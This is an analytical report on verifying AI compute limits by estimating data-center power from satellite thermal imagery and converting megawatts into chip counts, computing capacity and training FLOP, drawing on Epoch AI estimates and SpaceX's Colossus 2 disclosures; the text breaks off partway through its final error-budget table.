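SynMax offers a drone inspection for $1,000, but Koopmanschap and Barten note that aerial surveillance requires either cooperation or a covert operation, so a verifier could not simply fly a drone over a rival's territory. A thermal satellite can observe the site without cooperation or a covert operation.

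The free thermal images from Landsat 8, a US satellite, have a resolution of 100 m, so a single pixel covers a hectare and could combine a data center's coolers, roof and parking lot into one temperature. Landsat 8's surface temperatures typically have a bias of less than one degree Celsius, according to *Thermal amplification by large-footprint buildings in cold-climate cities*. *Satellite-derived Land Surface Temperatures Strongly Mischaracterise Urban Heat Hazard* (2025) identifies the mixing of surfaces within a pixel as a general problem, along with cloud cover and the limitation that each image captures only one moment. Friedland (2025) used Landsat images in an exploratory study of an Atlanta data center. Rogelberg (2026), in *Data centers are so hot their ‘heat island’ effect is raising temperatures*, reports a study that found warming up to six miles from data centers, though such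 warming does not measure how much power a site uses.

The British company SatVu takes much sharper images with its HotSat satellites, which have a resolution of 3.5 m, so about 800 of their pixels fit into one Landsat pixel. The first satellite photographed a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, which *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* puts at 700 MW. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) uses the image to show which substation units and cooling equipment were active. SatVu also promises monitoring "regardless of weather", which is doubtful because clouds block thermal infrared.

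The second satellite, HotSat-2, went into orbit in March 2026. SatVu's *First light, real insight* (2026) presents the satellite's first images, of two oil refineries and a gas plant in Australia that SatVu describes as running at 50% of capacity. This is a kind of load estimate, but SatVu gives no margin of error, and a data center's cooling may be harder to interpret.

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have converted infrared images of a data center into megawatts with a stated error. The difficulty is that a thermal camera measures the temperature of surfaces, while most of the heat leaves in moving air or water vapor. For a dry cooler, the relation is:

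heat removed per second = mass of air per second × heat capacity of air × rise in air temperature

To calculate how much heat a site's coolers are removing, an analyst would need to know the airflow as well as the temperature. Removing 100 MW with air that warms by 10°C takes about 10 tonnes of air per second. If the fans moved half as much air, it would have to warm by 20°C, and the coolers would look hotter while removing the same amount of heat. Evaporative towers are harder to assess from temperature, since most of their heat leaves in water vapor and their surfaces may be only slightly warmer than the surroundings.

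Scher and Thiergart suggest a test that does not require estimating power use. Chips that run constantly need constant cooling, so a working data center may stay within a narrow temperature range throughout the day. A verifier would need several images from different hours, including some at night, when the sun is not heating the roof. A bitcoin mine that ran around the clock could also pass this test.

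## How is a site's power converted into a number of chips?

A limit on AI hardware would apply to chips or their combined speed, so a verifier who has worked out a site's power must convert the megawatts into chips before checking a declaration. Epoch AI publishes the formulas it uses:

IT power = facility power ÷ peak PUE

number of chips = IT power ÷ (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

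Chip power is the manufacturer's power rating for one AI chip alone. Server overhead adds the power used by the rest of the server, such as ordinary processors, memory and networking parts. IT overhead adds the power used by computing equipment outside the AI servers, such as the switches that connect them.

### Where the constants come from

Epoch AI set the IT overhead at 1.14 after consulting experts and studying the reference design for Nvidia's 72-chip rack, the GB200 NVL72. It calculates the server overhead of Nvidia chips from data sheets and gets about 1.53 for this rack. Multiplying the two overheads gives the combined factor of 1.74. A GB200 chip rated at 1,200 watts therefore needs about 1.83 kW including its share of the server, and 2.09 kW of IT power in total.

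Epoch AI also uses 1.74 for servers from other makers, which assumes that Google's and Amazon's machines have about the same overhead as Nvidia's. That assumption may be quite wrong, since overhead varies a lot even between generations of Nvidia servers.

Epoch AI bases its peak PUE defaults of 1.2 and 1.4 mostly on averages. It cites an Uptime Institute average of 1.44 for data centers of at least 30 MW, a SemiAnalysis figure of 1.35 for a typical site that rents out space, and Google's 1.09. The 1.4 default looks a little low for a peak when Uptime's average is 1.44, although that average presumably includes many older sites without liquid cooling. Across the 99 sites that Epoch AI covers, facility power is 1.3 times IT power.

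### SpaceX's figures for Colossus 2

Companies rarely publish both the number of chips at a site and the power they need. SpaceX, which acquired xAI in February 2026, is an exception. Its *S-1/A* (2026), an amended version of the registration document that US companies file before selling shares to the public, lists about 110,000 GB200 processors and 210 MW of "compute power" for the first cluster at Colossus 2, or 1.91 kW per chip. Epoch AI interprets "compute power" as the power for the servers alone, so it multiplies the 210 MW by 1.14 to get the 239 MW of IT power that it compared with the site's chillers.

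Each chip has a peak speed of about 5 × 10^15 FLOP/s in 8-bit arithmetic, 2.53 times that of an H100, so 110,000 of them equal about 278,000 H100-equivalents.

Epoch AI's reading of "compute power" is probably right. SpaceX's figure of 1.91 kW per chip is 4% above the data-sheet estimate for a chip with its share of the server, and 9% below the estimate for all IT equipment. SpaceX also reports about 100,000 H100s and 130 MW for the first cluster at Colossus 1, or 1.3 kW per chip. Nvidia's eight-chip H100 server draws at most 10.2 kW, or 1.28 kW per chip, so SpaceX's figure again fits the servers alone. An H100 is rated at only 700 watts, so its server overhead is a factor of about 1.86. Applying the 1.74 factor to a site full of H100s would overcount the chips by about a fifth.

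The match is weaker evidence than it looks because SpaceX may never have measured the power. *Musk* (2026), a news report on the filing, quotes the company's definition of "nameplate compute draw" as the number of installed chips multiplied by their "all-in power draw". If SpaceX calculated the 210 MW similarly, it started from a chip count and a power rating, much as Epoch AI does.

SpaceX gives figures for two later expansions as well, and Epoch AI dates them from satellite images:

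| Date | Chips added | Compute power added | Total IT power | Total H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 110,000 GB200 | 210 MW | 239 MW | 278,000 |
| April 2026 | 110,000 GB300 | 220 MW | 490 MW | 556,000 |
| June 2026 | at least 220,000 GB300 | over 400 MW | 946 MW | 1,112,000 |

The June total is closer to a minimum than a best estimate, because SpaceX gave only lower limits for that expansion. The GB300s it added in April need 2.0 kW each. At that rate, another 220,000 would need 440 MW, bringing the site's IT power to 992 MW.

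The filing also describes the June expansion as one SpaceX expected to bring online, and Epoch AI's evidence that this happened on time is the equipment outside. Epoch AI estimated 850 MW from the cooling equipment and found enough generation for about 900 MW of IT power, only 5% below 946 MW. The site could probably support nearly all of the chips, but neither estimate is evidence that they had arrived. Epoch AI still gave 946 MW in early November but has since raised its figure to 1,246 MW and 1,475,000 H100-equivalents, which makes Colossus 2 the largest site it tracks, ahead of New Carlisle.

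SpaceX's company-wide totals are harder to use. Its nameplate compute draw was about 1 GW at the end of March 2026, while Epoch AI's estimates for Colossus 1 and 2 in early April add up to 830 MW of IT power. Either SpaceX's "all-in" figure includes some cooling, or the company had installed chips that Epoch AI had not yet counted. SpaceX (2026) told investors that the total had reached 1.4 GW by the end of June, and EconoTimes' *SpaceX Reports 1.7 Gigawatts of Compute Capacity as Sites Expand* (2026) gives 1.7 GW for September. Elon Musk's statements are less reliable than the company's filing. In January he claimed 1 GW for Colossus 2 alone, when satellite images reportedly showed cooling for 350 MW (*Musk*).

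### Starting from power alone

An analyst usually knows a site's power but has to guess which chips it uses. Suppose an analyst had established that Colossus 2 had 335 MW of facility power in October 2025 (239 MW of IT power multiplied by a peak PUE of 1.4). The table gives the results of different guesses. It uses the data-sheet estimate for the GB200, and SpaceX's figures multiplied by 1.14 for the other two chips.

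| Assumed chip | IT power per chip | Chips at peak PUE 1.4 | H100-equivalents | Chips at peak PUE 1.2 | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GB200 | 2.09 kW | 115,000 | 290,000 | 134,000 | 338,000 |
| GB300 | 2.28 kW | 105,000 | 265,000 | 122,000 | 309,000 |
| H100 | 1.48 kW | 161,000 | 161,000 | 188,000 | 188,000 |

With the right chip and PUE, the count is only 4% above SpaceX's 110,000. Choosing a peak PUE of 1.2 instead of 1.4 raises any of the counts by 17%. Mistaking GB200s for GB300s makes little difference, but an analyst who mistook them for H100s would report 161,000 chips, nearly 50% more than SpaceX had. The analyst would also underestimate the computing capacity by about two fifths, because an H100 does much less computing per watt. This mistake could lead to a false accusation under a limit on the number of chips, or hide a violation of a limit on FLOP/s.

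Such a mistake would be easy to make in Memphis, where xAI's two sites use different mixes of chips. Epoch AI puts Colossus 1, which holds mostly older chips, at 276,000 H100-equivalents on 340 MW of IT power, but Anthropic, which rents the whole site, put the number of chips there at more than 220,000. Colossus 2 had almost exactly the same computing capacity as Colossus 1 in October 2025.

Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025), in *xAI's Colossus 2*, made an estimate of this kind months before the filing. They counted 119 air-cooled chillers at the site in August 2025, put the cooling capacity at about 200 MW, and concluded that it was enough for roughly 110,000 GB200 chips. They had the right chip type, and SpaceX later gave the same number, but the exact match was partly luck. At 2.09 kW per chip, 200 MW of IT power would support only about 96,000 chips. Their estimate works out at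 1.82 kW per chip, which leaves nothing for IT equipment outside the servers. This roughly offset their cooling figure, which was well below the 239 MW that the site needed.

### Inferring the chip type

When a company does not disclose which chips a site uses, Epoch AI first considers who owns the site. Google mostly installs its own TPUs and Amazon its own Trainium chips, while Meta, Microsoft and xAI mainly buy from Nvidia. Another Epoch AI database estimates how many chips of each type the large companies own over time. Epoch AI assumes that about three months pass between a chip's sale and its installation, then matches a building's opening date to the chips its owner was receiving at the time. For example, it assumes that a Microsoft site running by the second quarter of 2025 uses Nvidia B200s, and that a Google site opened in early 2026 uses a mix of two TPU generations.

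The company that uses a site is a much poorer guide to which chips it contains than the company that owns the chips. Anthropic runs its models on Google TPUs at Lake Mariner, Amazon's Trainium at New Carlisle and Nvidia chips at the two Colossus sites. The type of chip affects the count because power per chip varies. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* implies about 1.67 kW of IT power for each TPU at Lake Mariner, compared with 2.21 kW for each Nvidia B300 at Meta's site in Aiken.

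Ownership records can also be circular. Epoch AI's figures for xAI's chips come from its own analysis of xAI's data centers, and its figures for Amazon's chips come partly from the same kind of analysis. It therefore relies only on the parts of the database with independent sources. That may leave little for xAI, which makes SpaceX's filing especially valuable.

A new guess about who owns a site's chips can greatly change an estimate. On October 30, 2026, Epoch AI named Meta as the likely chip owner at QTS Cedar Rapids, a site under development, and marked the attribution as speculative. Its projection for the site fell 39%, from 3,669,000 to 2,251,000 H100-equivalents, with no listed change in power. Epoch AI had previously assumed 325,400 of Nvidia's Rubin chips, but now expected 196,800 of them and 202,000 of the older B300s.

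A week later, Epoch AI revised its estimate for a site that was already running, Huawei's data center in Wuhu, China. The estimated IT power barely changed, from 199 to 197 MW, but the computing capacity fell by 45%, from 97,000 to 53,000 H100-equivalents. The earlier estimate assumed about 100,700 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips. The new one assumes 172,800 chips of four types, 72% more in total. Nearly half are H20s, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market to comply with US export rules. Epoch AI's usual margin, a factor of 1.4, applies to IT power and does not cover errors in the assumed number and type of chips.

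Rival governments are harder to assess than cloud companies, because a state that wanted to hide a cluster could buy its chips through intermediaries or make them domestically. A verifier would then have no reliable ownership record to start from.

### Superchips, dies and sparsity

Even a published chip count can be wrong by a factor of two, because "GB200" has more than one meaning. Strictly, a GB200 is a "superchip", a module that combines two B200 chips with an ordinary processor. An NVL72 rack holds 36 superchips, or 72 B200s. Each B200 consists of two dies (pieces of silicon), so someone counting dies would get 144. Epoch AI finds that industry sources who write "50,000 GB200 NVL72 chips" usually mean 50,000 B200s, and certainly not 50,000 racks.

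Power figures can help show whether a reported count refers to superchips or individual chips. If SpaceX's 110,000 GB200 processors were superchips, the first cluster at Colossus 2 would contain 220,000 B200s, and each would have only 0.95 kW for itself and its share of the server. The chip alone needs 1.2 kW, so SpaceX almost certainly counted individual B200s.

An analyst can also misread a chip's speed from its data sheet. Nvidia normally lists speeds "with sparsity", which assumes that half the numbers in part of the calculation are zeros that the chip can skip. Most frontier training runs do not use this feature, as far as Epoch AI knows, so the relevant speed is half the listed one. For the H100 in 8-bit arithmetic, the relevant speed is 1.979 × 10^15 FLOP/s and the listed speed is 3.958 × 10^15. Using the listed speed for both the H100 and the GB200 would still give the right number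 of H100-equivalents, because the factor of two cancels. Using it for the GB200 alone would give Colossus 2's first cluster 556,000 H100-equivalents, double the correct figure.

### Empty racks and ordinary servers

The formulas give the number of chips a site could power if AI servers used all its capacity, but owners often install power and cooling before the chips. New Project Media's *Musk says SpaceX targeting 20 GW of AI power and cooling infrastructure* (2026) reports that SpaceX plans to build more of both than its chips will need at first. Musk gave a tentative target of 20 GW of power and cooling by the end of 2027, which he doubted the company would reach, and expected the chips to total closer to 10 GW than 5 GW. If SpaceX did reach 20 GW with 10 GW of chips, an analyst working from substations and coolers would estimate roughly twice as many chips as the company had.

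Ordinary servers also lead the formula to overcount AI chips. The IT overhead of 1.14 allows for equipment that supports the AI servers, but not for a hall of machines that run websites or store files. At a mixed campus, the formula would treat the power for those machines as power for AI chips. Even at sites built for AI, customers need some ordinary equipment. SpaceX's agreements with Anthropic cover about 325,000 Nvidia chips, along with ordinary processors and a very large amount of storage.

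An owner could also fit in more chips than the formula allows by running each below its rated power. An electricity meter would not reveal this, and would only partly help detect empty racks. Empty racks draw no power, but a low reading could also come from full racks whose chips are mostly idle.

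## How much do chip generation and numerical precision change the computing per megawatt?

Two sites with the same power can differ severalfold in computing capacity, partly because of chip design and partly because of how many bits the chips use for each number. The developer chooses the number of bits in software, and an outsider cannot see that choice.

### Number formats

A computer stores a number as a row of bits, each 0 or 1, and a number format fixes how many bits there are and what they mean. Floating-point formats work like scientific notation, with one bit for the sign, some for the exponent and the rest for the digits. Sixteen bits allow 65,536 patterns, eight bits allow 256 and four bits allow 16. The usual 4-bit format can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4, 6 and their negatives.

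Longer number formats are more precise but, as Epoch AI notes, they need more storage and computing. When the numbers are half as long, the same memory and wiring can deliver twice as many per second. The circuits that multiply them are also smaller, so more fit on a chip. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* gives the rough rule that halving the precision doubles a chip's speed. The rule describes how designers have usually divided up their chips, and Nvidia's newest generation departs from it.

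### Computing per watt by chip generation

The table gives floating-point speeds without sparsity, in trillions of FLOP/s. A dash means that the chip has no floating-point mode of that length.

| Chip | Speed at 16 / 8 / 4 bits | Power with server share | Speed per watt at 16 / 8 / 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 (2020) | 312 / – / – | 0.73 kW | 0.43 / – / – |
| Nvidia H100 (2022) | 989 / 1,979 / – | 1.28 kW | 0.77 / 1.55 / – |
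| Nvidia GB200 (2024) | 2,500 / 5,000 / 10,000 | 1.83 kW | 1.37 / 2.73 / 5.46 |
| Nvidia GB300 (2025) | 2,500 / 5,000 / 15,000 | 2.00 kW | 1.25 / 2.50 / 7.50 |
| Nvidia Rubin (2026) | 4,000 / 17,500 / 35,000 | 2.50 kW (see below) | 1.60 / 7.00 / 14.0 |
| Huawei Ascend 910B (2022) | 376 / – / – | 0.61 kW | 0.61 / – / – |
| Huawei Ascend 910C (2024) | 752 / – / – | 1.07 kW | 0.70 / – / – |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT (2026) | 486 / 919 / 1,783 | 1.56 kW | 0.31 / 0.59 / 1.14 |

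The speeds of the three newest Nvidia chips come from Nvidia's data sheets, and those of the 950DT come from Huawei. The 16-bit speeds of the older chips come from *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025).

The power figures are less certain than the speeds. NVIDIA's *Hardware* puts a GB200 rack at about 120 kW, or 1.67 kW per chip, while Supermicro lists 125 to 135 kW for its version, so the table's 1.83 kW may be up to 10% too high. The GB300 figure is SpaceX's. The A100 figure is the chip's rated power multiplied by 1.82, the overhead that Epoch AI derived from NVIDIA's H100 server. The figures for the two Ascend 910s use the GB200's multiplier of 1.53, which is only an assumption. Rubin's figure is based on NVIDIA's estimate of 40,000 chips in a 100 MW "AI factory", so it covers more equipment than the others and makes Rubin look somewhat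 less efficient than it is.

The 16-bit column shows the gains from better chips at constant precision. Computing per watt rose by a factor of about 1.8 from the A100 to the H100 and again from the H100 to the GB200, for a total factor of 3.2 in four years, or 34% a year. A developer who went from 16-bit arithmetic on A100s to 4-bit arithmetic on GB200s would get nearly 13 times as much computing per watt, a factor of 3.2 from the chips multiplied by 4 from using a quarter of the bits.

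The GB300 is newer than the GB200 but no faster at 8 or 16 bits. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72* confirms that only the 4-bit speed and the memory improved, while the chip's rated power rose to 1,400 watts. In the table, its 8-bit computing per watt is therefore about 8% below the GB200's. The gap would be 5% with SpaceX's figure for the GB200 (1.91 kW) and 17% with NVIDIA's 120 kW for a rack. Lockwood lists 4,500 trillion FLOP/s at 8 bits for the B300 version used in ordinary eight-chip servers, 10% less than for the version in the large rack.

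Rubin's gains from the new chip generation and from lower precision are hard to separate. Rubin is 1.6 times as fast as the GB200 at 16 bits but 3.5 times as fast at 8 and 4 bits, and going from 16 to 8 bits on a Rubin more than quadruples its speed. Nvidia evidently designed the chip to favor the shorter formats. Epoch AI repeats Nvidia's claim that Rubin delivers 5.4 times the performance per megawatt of the previous generation. The data sheets support a factor of about three to four at 8 bits, depending on how much equipment the 100 MW includes, so the 5.4 figure probably comes from a particular workload.

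Huawei's computing per watt at 16 bits has fallen. The 910C comes close to the H100, but the newer 950DT achieves less than half as much as the 910C. Epoch AI reports that Huawei shrank the silicon from two pieces of about 665 mm² to two of about 400 mm², probably because smaller pieces are easier to make without defects. The 950DT adds 8-bit and 4-bit floating-point modes, but even at 8 bits it reaches only 0.59 trillion FLOP/s per watt, based on the 100 kW that Huawei gives for a 64-chip cabinet. That power may be closer to a maximum than a typical draw, which would make the 0.59 figure too low. Huawei's air-cooled server with eight of the same chips reaches 0.44, based on Huawei's maximum of 14.5 kW.

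The table omits Google's and Amazon's chips because there is no reliable power figure for them. Epoch AI could not find a rated power for some custom chips, including one of Google's TPUs. Its estimates for whole sites, given below, are the best available substitute.

### Training with fewer bits

Low precision is easier to use for inference than for training, because training depends on very small changes to the model's parameters. Suppose a parameter has the value 1 and a training step should raise it by 0.001. In a common 8-bit format, the next number above 1 is 1.125, so the result rounds back to 1 and the change is lost. Developers avoid this by keeping a master copy of the parameters at higher precision, usually 32 bits, and using low precision only for the large multiplications that take up most of the training time.

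Many of the values are also too small for a short format. The numbers 0.0001, 0.0002 and 0.0003 would all become zero in the 4-bit format above. If the software first scales them up by a factor of 20,000, they become 2, 4 and 6, which the format can represent exactly. The chip stores the scaling factor once for the whole group and corrects for it after the multiplication. Smaller groups give better accuracy, because one unusually large number then distorts the scale for fewer other numbers, but they need more scaling factors.

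Between 2019 and 2025, AI training moved from 32-bit to 16-bit number formats and partly to 8-bit, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025). The best-known early example of large-scale 8-bit training is DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024 with 671 billion parameters, trained on 14.8 trillion tokens (pieces of words). According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, the company gave each group of 128 values, or each 128-by-128 block of parameters, its own scaling factor and kept sensitive parts such as the attention calculation at higher precision.

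DeepSeek tested the method on two smaller models, of about 16 billion and 230 billion parameters. It trained each on roughly a trillion tokens, both with and without 8-bit arithmetic. The loss, a measure of prediction error, differed by less than 0.25% between the two versions. This is good evidence that 8-bit training has little effect on quality, though nobody trained a 16-bit version of the full model for comparison.

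There is less evidence for 4-bit training. In *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), Nvidia's researchers trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens using the company's own 4-bit format, which has a scaling factor for every 16 values. They also rounded gradients randomly, so that 2.3 becomes 3 about 30% of the time and 2 otherwise, and the errors tend to cancel. The loss stayed within 1% of an 8-bit run for most of the training and ended slightly more than 1.5% above it. Scores on a standard knowledge test were almost identical. The comparison was with an 8-bit run, so it leaves out any quality lost in going from 16 to 8 bits.

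Nvidia announced in December 2025 that it would use the 4-bit format for two much larger models, Nemotron 3 Super and Ultra, with about 100 billion and 500 billion parameters. The Rubin data sheet now lists a separate speed for 4-bit training, so Nvidia evidently expects customers to want it.

The safeguards eat into the gain in speed. Nvidia's researchers kept about 16% of the model's main layers at 16 bits. On a GB200, if all these layers took equal work, the 4-bit ones would need half as long as at 8 bits and the 16-bit ones twice as long:

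0.84 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 2 = 0.74

The run would be about 1.35 times as fast as one entirely at 8 bits, instead of twice as fast. On a Rubin, the same mixture would be slower than running entirely at 8 bits, because the chip's 16-bit mode is so much slower than its lower-precision modes. A developer using Rubins would presumably try to run the 16-bit parts at 8 bits.

### The spread between real sites

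Epoch AI's estimates make it possible to compare whole sites. The last column divides computing capacity by IT power.

| Site | Chips | IT power | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate Abilene | Nvidia | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | 1,240 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Nvidia | 636 MW | 769,000 | 1,210 |
| Colossus 2 | Nvidia | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 | 1,180 |
| Meta Prometheus | mainly Nvidia | 676 MW | 770,000 | 1,140 |
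| Google Omaha | Google TPU | 237 MW | 199,000 | 840 |
| New Carlisle | Amazon Trainium | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | 790 |
| Huawei Horinger | Ascend 910B and 910C | 170 MW | 81,000 | 480 |

New Carlisle has about a quarter more power than Abilene but a fifth less computing capacity, so Epoch AI ranks it second by power and third by computing. Abilene has 2.6 times as much computing per megawatt as Horinger, a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia.

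The top four sites are within 9% of one another in computing per megawatt, as expected if they mostly use the same generation of Nvidia chips. A GB200 needs 2.09 kW of IT power, or about 1,210 H100-equivalents per megawatt, while a GB300 provides about 1,110. A site using only H100s would provide about 680. Amazon's Trainium chips at New Carlisle fall between the H100 and the GB200, closer to the H100.

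Epoch AI derives these ratios from the chips it believes each site contains, so they are less independent of the data sheets than they look. Nobody has measured the computing per megawatt at Horinger. The figure of 480 mostly reflects the efficiency of the Ascend 910B and 910C, and it would change if Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* had the wrong mix of chips.

An analyst who knew only that a site had 100 MW of IT power could estimate its computing capacity at anywhere from 48,000 H100-equivalents, with Horinger's chips, to 124,000, with Abilene's. With Rubins, the figure would be at least 350,000. The choice of chip can therefore change the estimate by a factor of seven, compared with the factor of 1.4 that Epoch AI allows for error in the power estimate.

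### Where the 8-bit yardstick misleads

Epoch AI measures computing at 8 bits because it believes that most frontier training runs use 8-bit floating-point numbers. The number of H100-equivalents is a poor guide to how many operations a site can perform if it trains at another precision. At 16 bits, a GB200 site runs at half its 8-bit rating and a Rubin site at less than a quarter. At 4 bits, GB200s and Rubins run at twice their 8-bit rating and GB300s at three times. A GB200 and a GB300 therefore each count as 2.53 H100-equivalents, although the GB300 is 50% faster at 4 bits.

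Differences in numerical precision distort comparisons between countries most. The Ascend 910B and 910C have no 8-bit floating-point mode, but they can do 8-bit integer arithmetic, and Epoch AI counts either kind. The figure of 81,000 H100-equivalents for Horinger therefore relies on integer arithmetic, which developers rarely use for frontier training. If Horinger trained at 16 bits and Abilene at 8, Abilene would perform about five times as many operations per megawatt as Horinger, instead of 2.6 times.

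A possible remedy is to count bits as well as operations. US export rules do this with a measure called total processing power, which multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of the numbers it processes. Epoch AI uses the same measure to compare Huawei's output with Nvidia's. In trillions of FLOP/s times bits, a GB200 scores 40,000 at 16, 8 and 4 bits. A GB300 scores 40,000 at 16 or 8 bits and 60,000 at 4, while a Rubin scores 64,000 at 16 bits and 140,000 at 8 or 4. The rules take the highest value, so each chip gets a single number however its owner uses it.

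Weighting operations by their bit length works reasonably well for a limit on hardware. Under a limit on the size of a training run, however, a developer could halve the counted size by moving from 8 bits to 4, and the model would be almost as good if Nvidia's results hold for larger models. A plain count of operations would prevent this, but it treats a 4-bit operation as equal to a 16-bit one that takes several times as much hardware. Drafters would have to specify the precision or accept one of these distortions.

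An outsider estimating an upper limit on a site's training capacity needs to assume the fastest number format its chips support, which is 4-bit for recent chips. For GB300s, this limit is three times the 8-bit figure, though the safeguards described above would keep a real run well below the limit.

### How a limit in megawatts loosens

A limit in megawatts allows more computing every year as chips improve, although its advantage is that power is what outsiders can estimate best. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) found that efficiency at 16-bit precision doubled about every two years. The November 2026 overview of AI chips repeats the 40% but gives an inconsistent doubling time of 2.7 years, which would mean growth of only 29% a year. Epoch AI also says that Nvidia's B200 does about three times as much computing per watt as the A100 did four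 years earlier, which is an improvement of 32% a year. Pilz and colleagues found 34% a year for whole AI supercomputers, almost entirely because of better chips. A range of 30–40% a year is therefore safer than the single figure of 40%.

At those rates, a 100 MW limit set in 2026 would by 2031 allow as much computing as roughly 370 to 540 MW does today. These trends also leave out gains from using fewer bits per number. A company that switched from 16-bit training on H100s to 8-bit training on GB200s got 3.5 times as much computing per watt in one chip generation, with about half of the gain coming from the change of format. Epoch AI sees little or no room to shrink numbers below 4 bits, so this source of growth should soon run out.

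Computing per megawatt also improves in jumps. At 8 bits, a Rubin site has nearly three times the computing per megawatt of a GB200 site if Nvidia's 100 MW covers only IT power, and more if it includes cooling. At 16 bits, the gain is only about a third. A trend measured at 16 bits would have badly underestimated the effect of this generation on a site that trains at 8 bits.

The owner of an existing site can exploit these gains without building anything. Replacing H100s with Rubins could multiply the site's computing capacity by about five within the same power limit, while the substation, the number of coolers and the electricity bill might barely change. Owners have commercial reasons to upgrade anyway. According to Epoch AI, the median time between a leading chip's release and the last frontier model trained on it was 3.9 years. A verifier relying on satellite images might never notice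 the replacement, though deliveries of new chips would be a clue.

Even so, a limit in megawatts would greatly slow the growth of computing. Pilz and colleagues found that the performance of leading supercomputers grew by a factor of 2.5 a year, while their power needs doubled each year. If power had stayed fixed, better chips alone would have increased performance by a factor of about 1.34 a year. Power has lately been rising even faster, with the record power use at a single site doubling every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*.

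To hold computing constant, an agreement could lower the power limit each year, by about 23% if efficiency grows by 30% and by 29% if it grows by 40%. Owners would have to replace old chips or switch some off, and the burden would differ between parties. A limit of 1,000 MW would already allow 1.24 million H100-equivalents at a site like Abilene but only 480,000 at one like Horinger. Epoch AI expects Horinger's next new building, with Ascend 950DTs, to add 37,000 H100-equivalents on 135 MW, or only about 270 per megawatt. China would have good reason to reject cuts based on Nvidia's progress, since its own newest hardware may need more power for the same computing than the hardware it already has.

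## How much training can a site of known power complete?

The last link of the chain, from computing capacity to a completed training run, adds time and two quantities that depend on how the owner uses the site:

training FLOP = chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilization × time × share of the site used

Take a site with 100 MW of IT power. At the Colossus 2 ratio of 110,000 GB200s to 239 MW, it holds about 46,000 chips, each with an 8-bit peak of 5 × 10^15 FLOP/s. Suppose the owner gives the whole site to one run for 90 days (7.8 million seconds) and gets 30% of the peak:

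46,000 × 5 × 10^15 × 0.30 × 7.8 × 10^6 × 1 ≈ 5.4 × 10^26 FLOP

That is about the size of xAI's Grok 4, which Epoch AI still listed in September 2026 as the largest known training run. The site would pass 10^26 FLOP after 17 days.

### Utilization

For a completed run, utilization works out as:

utilization = FLOP the training procedure requires ÷ (chips × peak FLOP/s × running time)

The numerator counts each necessary operation once. If a crash destroys an hour of work, repeating it adds running time but no useful FLOP.

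Communication lowers utilization because chips must wait for one another's gradients, and the wait tends to grow with the number of chips. Memory also lowers it, because the arithmetic circuits can often multiply numbers faster than the memory delivers them. Memory also fills up, so developers often discard intermediate results and recalculate them later, and those extra operations don't count toward utilization.

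Larger clusters lose more training time to faults. If each chip or its connections had a fault that interrupted work once every five years on average, a cluster of 46,000 chips would have one about every 57 minutes, and a single fault typically stops the whole run. Developers therefore save the model's state regularly and restart from the last copy. With a save every ten minutes and a five-minute restart, each fault would waste an average of five minutes of work plus the five minutes of restarting, or about a sixth of the total time.

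*Scaling Intelligence* (2025), by the energy research institute EPRI and Epoch AI, puts most large training runs at 30–40% utilization, with no clear trend over time. A chip at 35% utilization still draws much more than 35% of its rated power, because waiting and moving data also use electricity. The report cites an estimate that AI servers draw about 70% of their rated power on average, so electricity use is a poor guide to utilization.

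A utilization figure means little unless the precision of the peak it refers to is stated. The table gives both versions of the figure for three runs on H100s, using estimates from Epoch AI and EPRI.

| Run | Chips and time | FLOP | Share of 16-bit peak | Share of 8-bit peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024, historical) | about 14,700 for 90 days | 3.8 × 10^25 | 34% | 17% |
| Grok 3 (2025) | 100,000 for about 120 days | 3.5 × 10^26 | 34% | 17% |
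| Grok 4 (2025) | 246 million chip-hours | 5 × 10^26 | 57% | 29% |

The chip count for Llama 3.1 is inferred by dividing Epoch AI's power figure for the run, 22 MW, by EPRI's figure of about 1.5 kW per H100 in a large cluster.

EPRI wrote in August 2025 that most recent models had trained at 16 bits, so its 30–40% utilization range applies mainly to 16-bit training. It also warned that utilization might be lower at 8 bits. The example above uses 30% of 8-bit peak, which is plausible, but the main evidence for it here is the Grok 4 row, which also has problems.

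### How long runs last

Many recent frontier training runs lasted around 100 days. Among the large models EPRI looked at, Falcon-180B had the longest disclosed run, at 180 days. Epoch AI finds that training time for the largest language models has grown about 40% a year since 2020, and expects commercial considerations to limit runs to about nine months.

The reasoning behind the limit is simple. A developer who has to finish by a fixed date can start earlier and get more days of computing, but is then stuck with older chips and methods. If progress multiplies the value of a day's computing by e^g each year, a run of L years is worth

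L × e^(−gL)

which is greatest when L = 1/g. Epoch AI estimates that better algorithms multiply what a given amount of computing can achieve by 3 each year, and that better chips multiply computing per dollar by 1.35. Then g = ln(3 × 1.35) ≈ 1.40, and the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. Epoch AI's range is 6.1 to 14.2 months.

A verifier shouldn't rely on this limit on run length, because it comes from competition, which an international agreement might weaken. If the agreement froze the supply of chips and algorithmic progress slowed to a factor of 1.5 a year, the same formula would give a limit of about two and a half years. A developer that cared more about secrecy than speed might also train for longer than is commercially optimal.

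### The error budget

The next table starts from the 100 MW example and changes one factor at a time. The range for IT power uses Epoch AI's factor of 1.4. The other ranges are rough judgments of how uncertain an outsider might be about a site with unknown chips.

| Factor | Range | Training FLOP | Error factor | Share of total uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IT power | 71 to 140 MW | 3.8 to 7.5 × 10^26 | 1.4 | 3% |
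| Chip type | Ascend 910B/C mix to Nvidia Rubin | 2.2 to 16 × 10^26 | 2.7 | 24% |
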